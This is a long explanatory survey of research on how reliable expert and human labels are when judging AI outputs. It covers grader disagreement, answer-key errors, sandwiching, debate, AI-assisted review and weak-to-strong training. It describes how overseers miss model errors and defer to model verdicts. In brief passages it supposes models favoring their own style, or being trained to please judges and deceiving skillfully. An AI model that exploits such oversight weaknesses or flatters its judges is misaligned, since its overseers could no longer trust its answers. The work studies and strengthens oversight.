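Professional work has clearer standards than research taste, but experts still often disagree when they grade it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast, took an experienced professional about seven hours on average.

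For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation saw the request, any files that came with it, and two or more finished pieces of work without their makers' names. They ranked the work and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers recorded 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and ½ for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so two graders half agree when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie.

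By this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time. Agreement was lower when the grader judged answers from capable OpenAI models. OpenAI also made GPT-5, so this fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor answers like their own.

In a separate check, other experts rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They judged the model's work better in 23% of the ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest.

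We can't tell how much of this disagreement is noise, because the study does not report graders' consistency on repeated comparisons and did not have them discuss their choices. Carelessness seems unlikely to be the main cause when they spent an hour on each comparison. Vague instructions probably explain little, since graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. But Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders often judged style, structure and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who cares most about layout and one who cares most about calculations could reasonably rank them in opposite orders. Graders could also split this way because only one of them noticed a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

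Some graders may also have been able to tell who made the work, even with the names hidden. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If most graders recognized AI work and disliked it, this would be a systematic error that made them agree more with each other.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts can more easily tell weak work from a professional's and seldom prefer it. Some of the pattern also follows from the models' win rates. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked the model's work at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and only 52% about GPT-5. So agreement would fall as models approached the professional standard even if graders judged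 no better than chance.

Correcting agreement for chance would help show whether graders also find stronger work harder to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues say the usual chance-corrected measures are less suitable for their scores, which are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha can handle them. Whatever the cause, evaluators need more graders per task as models improve, because a single verdict is less informative when the two pieces of work are close in quality.

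### Experts on questions with a known answer

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether experts get it right as well as whether they agree. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this in *GPQA*, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote. Other people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the same field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among four options gives 25%. The low score of the people from other fields reflects a capability limit.

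The experts' own errors were more mixed. After answering, they could see the correct answer and the question writer's explanation. When Rein and colleagues discounted the clear mistakes that experts then recognized, accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. These mistakes make up about a quarter of the experts' errors if the discounted answers were counted as correct, and about a third if they were left out.

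Even this may overstate the amount of noise. An expert who recognizes a mistake after reading a good explanation may have slipped the first time or may have just learned something, and only a slip counts as labeler noise. A persuasive but wrong explanation could also lead an expert to retract a correct answer.

The remaining errors, on about a quarter of the answers, may not all come from missing knowledge. A doctorate in chemistry doesn't cover every specialty in chemistry, some questions may have been ambiguous, and the question writer may sometimes have been wrong. Someone would have to check the official answers to find out how often the writer was wrong.

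### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors have done this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions at the limits of expert knowledge with known, easily verified answers. They tried each submission on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final questions.

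FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, used one of its tools and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organizers later did their own check and revised their paper. They found an error rate of 18% on a similar set of questions, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. The error rate thus depends on how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

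Rejecting questions that AI models could answer probably made the problem worse. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 950 have correct official answers and 50 have wrong ones. If the models answer 80% of the 950 correctly, the filter leaves only 190 of them. Nearly all of the 50 stay, because a model that gives the right answer doesn't match the official one and is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong official answers rises from 5% to about 21%. The filter concentrates the question writers' mistakes in the test even if they were random slips.

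Review could have caught many of these errors, but experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Their approval therefore doesn't show that they shared the writer's mistake, because they may not have looked for it.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to accept the question unchanged. For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the second group of experts settled on a final version. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain.

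Some revisions only correct the explanation, so the exam has fewer than 1,143 wrong answers. The effect on models' scores gives a better idea of how common errors were. Seven models gained about 8 to 12 percentage points on the full set of text-only questions, and 30 to 40 points on those whose question or answer had changed. If these produced the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the set. Many of the changes correct the official answer, but others fix the question's wording or notation.

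How often experts could reach a decision depended heavily on the subject. Of the answers they did not accept unchanged, they left fewer than 4% undecided in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but about two thirds to three quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. Part of that gap comes from the audit's rules, under which questions in subjects without reliable ways to check an answer went straight to the uncertain group. More care can catch a wrong sign in a calculation, but it isn't enough when experts can't agree on what would count as proof.

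Some corrections fix simple mistakes, such as wrong molecular masses that made the numbers in a chemistry question inconsistent. Others are closer to differences of interpretation. One question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. Solvers had to say how often the second model accepts when the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which is correct in theory. Someone who runs these systems could reasonably defend the original answer, so this correction may reflect a disagreement about how to interpret the question.

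Using the higher scores as evidence that the corrections are right, as Zhai and colleagues do, also risks being circular, because AI models helped identify suspicious questions and suggested some of the repairs. If the experts sometimes deferred to a mistake that many models share, that would also raise the scores. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the experts made the final decisions and FutureHouse found a similar error rate in two subjects by comparing answers with published research.

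### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

People often argue that a test based on expert judgment can't measure performance above the rate at which experts agree with each other. On this view, if two experts agree on 71% of comparisons, a model that agrees with experts 71% of the time has done as well as anyone can, and a higher score would be meaningless.

The best possible score for predicting an expert's verdict is usually somewhat higher than the rate at which two experts agree. Suppose 70% of experts prefer one piece of work and 30% prefer the other. Two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time, but a judge who picks the more popular piece agrees with 70% of the experts. If average agreement between two experts is 71% and there are no ties, the best possible score is between 71% and 82%. It is near 71% if experts are unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, and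 near 82% if every task has a small minority. A model can therefore predict expert verdicts better than an individual expert does, whether the minority made mistakes or had good reasons.

But this ceiling applies to agreement with experts and doesn't measure how often the experts are right. If most experts share a mistake, a model that avoids it loses points. Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answers of some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On those questions, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% afterward, so some of the apparent limit on the models came from the answer key. In TASTE, most of the outside researchers preferred the other proposal on 16 of the 92 pairs, and a model that agrees with them on those pairs is marked wrong.

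One way around the limits of what labelers can judge is to score judgments by their outcomes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems. Each person or model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote and ran the code. The final score depended on how well the resulting system performed on a test, so no expert had to approve of the choices.

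The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the expert baseline, which was the best human attempt at each problem. The baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach comparable results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In TASTE, by contrast, the best model matched the researchers' labels only 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn's study shows that a test based on outcomes can detect a model that exceeds the experts, whereas a test based on matching experts would count the model's better choices as errors. It doesn't show that the researchers in TASTE were wrong. Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models that Baig and colleagues tested, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose results are easy to verify. Choosing the next experiment on a problem with quick feedback is a different skill from judging a proposal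 for safety research.

Finding out how proposals like those in TASTE would turn out is expensive. Researchers judged each one as a four-month project for two people with a computing budget of $15,000 a month, so carrying out both proposals in a pair would take 16 person-months and up to $120,000 of computing. The results might settle whether a technique works, but two researchers who weigh importance and novelty differently could still disagree about which project was better.

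## Do people still miss errors when given time, tools or AI help?

Giving labelers more time and help can test why they make errors. A labeler who skipped a line should catch the mistake on a slower reading, and one who lacks a fact should do better with a search engine or a well-informed assistant. Errors that disappear with time alone were probably slips. Errors that disappear only when people get new information came from a capability limit that help can overcome. Errors that persist in the same direction despite time and help are systematic.

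*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, prior beliefs, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the reasons human judgments of AI might be systematically wrong. It leaves open whether giving people more time is worthwhile, partly because slower judgments mean fewer labels.

To score this test, researchers have to count labelers' mistakes on right and wrong answers separately, as the Dawid–Skene model does. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who approves all its answers scores 75% and catches no errors. Someone who catches 60% of the wrong answers but rejects 20% of the right ones also scores 75%.

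### Poor discrimination and a leaning toward "correct"

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing errors. A labeler may be unable to tell wrong answers from right ones, or may sense a difference but reject an answer only when strongly convinced it is wrong. The theory assumes that every answer gives the labeler some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for wrong answers. The labeler rejects an answer when this impression passes a threshold.

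The calculation needs the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the labeler rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the labeler rejects. Discrimination, *d*′, and leaning, *c*, are then

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d*′ of 0 means the labeler can't tell right from wrong at all. A positive *c* means the labeler leans toward "correct".

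Researchers can measure both rates by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Since z(0.44) = −0.15 and z(0.10) = −1.28,

*d*′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

*c* = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

The experts could distinguish good ratings from bad ones to some extent, but they leaned toward accepting them. With the same discrimination and no leaning, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to 29% of the correct ratings. So their leaning accounts for about half of the errors they missed, and weak discrimination accounts for the rest. (This treats all the experts as one labeler and assumes that impressions of right and wrong ratings vary equally.)

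Leaning toward "correct" can be rational. It raised the experts' overall accuracy from about 71% to 79%, because most of the ratings were correct. It is still a problem if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Sandwiching tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without help from experts. The experts then score the results, which reveals mistakes that the non-experts could not see.

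Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version of this idea, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering four-choice questions, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about a 5,000-word story that participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit.

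| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who used the model did better than people or the model alone. But Bowman and colleagues warn that the results are too weak to justify using the method when the stakes are high. The participants saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible in real supervision. The researchers also left out one of the five people on each task because that person did far better than the others without help, and beat the model.

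On the exam questions, the remaining errors don't look much like random noise. Voting raised accuracy by 9 percentage points when people worked alone but by only 3 when they had the assistant, possibly because they all consulted the same assistant and believed the same false claims. The vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions and was wrong on 19% of those, about 16 of its 22 errors. Voting helped much more on the story questions, where people could ask the assistant for a quotation and check it against the text. The samples are small, though, and people answered different questions with and without the assistant.

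### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the conversations from that experiment. On exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up with the wrong answer had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This approach can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one detects an error.

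A rough calculation supports them. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest scores about 57%, as the participants did working alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions (its accuracy with a simple prompt), they score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%. The actual figure was 75%. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so people probably did some real checking there. Recchia and colleagues likewise found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy on that task.

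The message counts alone are weaker evidence, since people may talk longer about harder questions. But if participants were mostly filling gaps in the model's knowledge, their advantage should shrink as models learn more.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first scored 55%, close to guessing, and then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that scored 75% on its own. People who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone, and people who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%.

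In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that each participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had answered incorrectly. In the 192 cases where the model's answer was incorrect, participants reached the right answer 72 times (38%). Given their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right.

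| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' final accuracy | about 82% | 38% |
| Average change in the odds they gave the model's answer | × 4.5 | × 2.2 |

Participants moved toward wrong answers, though less than toward right ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d*′) and response bias (*c*) are both about 0.6. With sensitivity this low, participants would score highest overall by accepting nearly all of the model's answers.

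Even the 38% overstates how often people caught an error. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or skillfully deceptive.

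Reading arguments for both sides reduced deference, and participants who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the effect on overall accuracy was not significant. Telling half the participants about a possible bonus also had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against carelessness, because the bonus depended on whether another AI could benefit from imitating the participants' questions, not directly on getting answers right.

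### Twenty minutes of research

The main study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each judged 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions again covered law and Lojban, with surgery replacing the broader medical questions. Participants first estimated how likely each choice was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and made a new estimate. They made a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without other AI tools. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

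GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants scored slightly lower, at 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the group without suggestions, research doubled the average odds that participants assigned to the correct answer. Both can be true because the model was usually right, so more confidence in all its answers improved the average. Over the whole task, participants moved less toward the model's wrong answers than toward its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But the suggestions did not significantly change accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

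Their written explanations show how this happened. Many participants looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took that as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." This reasoning is sound only if the search would probably have exposed an error. If a model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 20% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, then a search that finds no problem should raise confidence in an answer only from 75% to 79%. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

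Ordinary slips don't explain these results well. In a second wave of the study, participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer. Accuracy without suggestions was 74% in both waves, though Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to waves at random, so this comparison is rough. Scores in the group without suggestions had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with about 6 expected by chance if participants had been equally likely to miss every question and had erred independently. This suggests that they tended to miss the same questions. Scores in the group with suggestions had a standard deviation of 6 points, so the pattern is less clear there.

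Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers. Perhaps the answers discouraged capable people from investigating for themselves. It could also be a coincidence, since two others scored 50% and 58% and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Misleading sources or a lack of background knowledge could also have caused the rise. To separate these causes, researchers would need a larger group that did the same research without seeing the model's answer. Whatever the cause, the rise is a systematic error because it favored the model's answer.

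The researchers say their null results apply to the simple methods and two-choice questions they tested, and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They did not try longer debates, and experts might have found the answers easier to check. They also used models from 2023. A newer assistant might suggest better research, but its remaining errors might be harder to find, especially if training had rewarded it for pleasing judges.

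### Does debate correct mistaken beliefs?

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The decline was larger among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

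*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The study deliberately included people who started with a false general belief about their topic, and they made up about half of the participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim, with three short turns each.

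| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, so at least some of these mistaken beliefs could be corrected. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started with unusually low accuracy, which left more room to improve. Debate's final score was 9 percentage points higher than consultancy's. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24 points for that gap.

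Voting seems to have removed few of the errors that remained after debate. In a reanalysis of judgments that were individually right 61.3% of the time, an unweighted vote raised accuracy only to 62.5%. A majority vote of three independent judges with that individual accuracy on every item would be right about 67% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence did better, because confident judges were more often right. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of the judgments remained. In a separate group, judges who discussed the question after the debate were no more accurate than before the discussion.

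Debate did not reliably help AI judges. When not told to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own best answer, is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no public test in which human judges supervising a leading model did better with another method than with open consultancy.

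### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help work. Participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and it was right on only 60.5% of them.

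Showing people the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when that verdict was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. If we treat disagreeing with the AI's verdict as flagging an error, *d*′ (discrimination) rose from about 0.85 to 1.17, while *c* (response bias) changed only from 0.14 to 0.23, so the evidence mainly improved discrimination.

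When people saw the reasoning and verdict as well, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences the AI judged correctly but fell significantly below the unassisted level on those it judged incorrectly. These effects largely canceled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Verdicts seem to have increased people's tendency to side with the AI more than their ability to find its mistakes. A one-turn debate had no significant effect, possibly because people ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help.

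In a follow-up with search results and quotations, individuals were right on 75% of the same difficult sentences, and a majority vote was right on 85%. Much of the individuals' remaining error was therefore noise, unlike in Bowman and colleagues' exam task.

Practice also helped. Individual accuracy without assistance on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in a later one. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate. So some of the original errors must have come from unfamiliarity with the task or from a lack of skill that people could acquire.

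In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some received a conventional explanation of an AI recommendation, while others received "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the evidence for different options. When the AI was wrong, evaluative assistance multiplied the odds of choosing the right provision by about 11 (95% confidence interval 4 to 28). For example, if 30% of people had chosen correctly with the conventional explanation, about 82% would have done so with evaluative assistance. People found it much harder to correct the AI when its choice was a near miss than when it was clearly outside the relevant law.

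Help that includes a recommendation can still work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for court cases in which one side had not responded. People without help did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement. People with help caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations that they would have rejected without help, but they gained more from following correct ones. These results may differ from Recchia and colleagues' partly because reviewers could check a specific requirement against the court documents, whereas a freelancer researching surgery had to find and understand the relevant facts first.

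### Finding the actual flaw

AI critiques can also point people to specific errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. However, checking a summary is fairly easy because the reader can compare it with the original text. Jain and colleagues mention a less encouraging result from programming, where OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

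Labelers may reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Someone might reject a flawed proof because one line looks strange, when that line is fine and the mistake comes later. With right-or-wrong labels, this counts as a success, but judging the next proof the same way could fail. Signal detection theory doesn't solve this problem, because it uses only whether the labeler accepted or rejected the answer.

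*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or identified what was wrong with it. Some errors occurred naturally in AI answers, and models or experts inserted others. Researchers can give the same solutions to people with and without help, and check whether help leads them to the annotated flaw or just makes them more suspicious.

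Recchia and colleagues scored AI models and some human experts on this harder task:

| | Human experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed medical solutions | 34% | 80% |
| Faulty arguments about computer programs | 60% | 77% |
| Faulty arguments that still reached the right verdict on a program | 26% | 40% |

The last row is the most worrying for labelers who judge by the final answer, because experts usually missed the flaws in arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program worked but the wrong reasons. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion about which flaw matters, because experts often disagreed in their descriptions. The medical figure comes from one clinician, whereas several helped establish the correct labels. A different AI model decided whether each description matched the experts' annotation, so some of its errors probably affected the scores.

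## Does a model trained on flawed labels copy the flaws?

Even with research, debate and AI help, people still approve some wrong answers, and developers may then train a model on those approvals. A model that learned the standard the labelers were trying to apply could become more accurate than they are, while one that learned to predict their labels perfectly would repeat all their mistakes. The simplest case to study is a fixed set of labels, where the model can't influence which answers the labelers see, as it can in reinforcement learning.

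### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The method, weak-to-strong training, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
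2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, or what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

The measure of success is "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of test images. A student trained on its labels was right on 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%, of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. A higher PGR, the share of the gap recovered, doesn't always mean higher accuracy. A weaker student in the same experiment was right on only 60.7% of images but recovered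 58% of its gap, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

Most of the experiments used language models related to GPT-4. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging for RLHF, which trains its reward model on that task.

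The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 60% of items in a two-choice task, a student that copies none of its errors can agree with it on at most 60% of items, so a student that agrees on 75% must have copied errors on at least 15% of items.

### Errors that labelers repeat and errors that students can predict

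Repeat agreement shows whether a labeler would make the same error again, but it does not always show whether a student model will copy that error. That depends on whether the student can predict the error from the item.

Suppose labelers can't tell which of two technical answers is right, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. Their repeat agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so their labels look like random guesses. But a model trained on thousands of these labels can learn that the longer answer has a 60% chance of winning. If it then has to choose, it picks the longer answer every time, even though the labelers did so only 60% of the time.

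A labeler who has misremembered the date of one battle will give the same wrong label every time, but nothing in the other items would help a student model predict this mistake. The student might memorize the wrong date, but this probably wouldn't affect its answers on other items.

Random errors do little harm when there are enough similar items. If 30% of the labels in a two-choice task are flipped at random, each item still has a 70% chance of getting the correct label, so a model that learns these probabilities and picks the more likely label is right. The model averages over similar items much as a vote averages over labelers.

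Students can tolerate even more noise when there are more possible answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models trained on tasks involving long numbers still performed well when the researchers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers with random numbers of the same length. The random numbers were nearly all different, so the errors didn't consistently favor any one wrong answer. The models' own labels did more harm than similarly accurate labels with random errors.

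Pure guesses on hard items don't teach a student anything wrong, but they leave it to learn from the easier items, which may not be enough. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers, and these models did no better on hard puzzles than models with no puzzle training. On language tasks, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

### The same error rate with different errors

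In Appendix E of their paper, Burns and colleagues kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and varied which items were mislabeled. The first experiment used science questions and very simple models, each of which combined some of the features that a language model had computed for each question. For example, a supervisor could use only the first few hundred features while its student could use all of them, so the student was able to reproduce all of its supervisor's answers.

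Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers then flipped enough correct labels at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on the flipped labels became much more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the original supervisor, so it had filtered out the added noise and kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

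The second experiment used full language models and more kinds of error, again at matched error rates. One version put the wrong labels on the longest questions, and another put them on the questions that were hardest for a well-trained model. PGR varied greatly between versions, as did the timing of the copying. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a weak model's errors they often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a very easy pattern to learn, students learned it much faster.

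The third experiment made copying easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The researchers also tested a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflict with the labels. In its simplest form, this replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student classifies it as right, which counts as 100%. With equal weights, the new target is 65%.

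| Average PGR | Original questions | Supervisor's verdict included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Training with the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Both methods nearly stopped working when the question included the labeler's verdict. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied a lot between tasks (0.046 ± 0.108). Real training questions don't include the verdict, but a student model that could work it out would be in a similar position.

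Burns and colleagues warn against reading too much into the good results with random errors. They point out that it is easy to choose errors that student models will filter out, but that such errors are very unlike the ones people make. A method that works despite randomly flipped labels may therefore fail on human labels.

### Real errors against random ones

In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) tested this warning on labels from people. The task was to mark the names in news articles and say whether each referred to a person, a place, an organization or something else. They used 5,885 sentences that had both corrected labels and flawed labels from several sources. For each source, they made a simulated version of the flawed labels by corrupting the corrected ones at random. The simulation matched how often the source confused each type of name with every other type,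 but not which names it got wrong.

The table shows how much each set of labels lowered a model's F1 score from the 94.0 it reached when trained on the corrected labels. F1 has a maximum of 100 and penalizes both missed names and wrong ones.

| Source of the labels | Share of errors | Points lost with real errors | Points lost with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 4.2 | 0.3 |
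| Majority vote of crowd workers | 36.6% | 23.5 | 21.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote of 16 automatic methods | 40.4% | 28.1 | 30.9 |

The experts made few errors, but these did fourteen times as much damage as random ones. In three quarters of them, the experts assigned a name to the wrong type. Some may reflect a different convention, for example about what counts as an organization, and a model can learn a convention as easily as a fact. Simulated errors did more damage than real ones in only one case, the vote of automatic methods. Across all six sources, models trained on the real errors scored an average of 2.5 points lower than those trained on simulated errors, even though the simulated labels contained slightly more errors.

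The examples suggest why. Crowd workers marked "Swiss" as a place, a mistake many people would make. The simulation marked "Grand Prix" as a place, which nothing else in the data supported.

Other comparisons mostly give similar results. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Changing 20% of the labels to random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Changing 20% to the most tempting wrong option lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as making 40% of the labels randomly wrong. With 10% random errors, the researchers couldn't detect any loss. But they ran each condition only once, and they used the test items to find the tempting options, which may exaggerate the difference. A language model wrote all the data, so the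 study doesn't directly show how human errors would affect accuracy.

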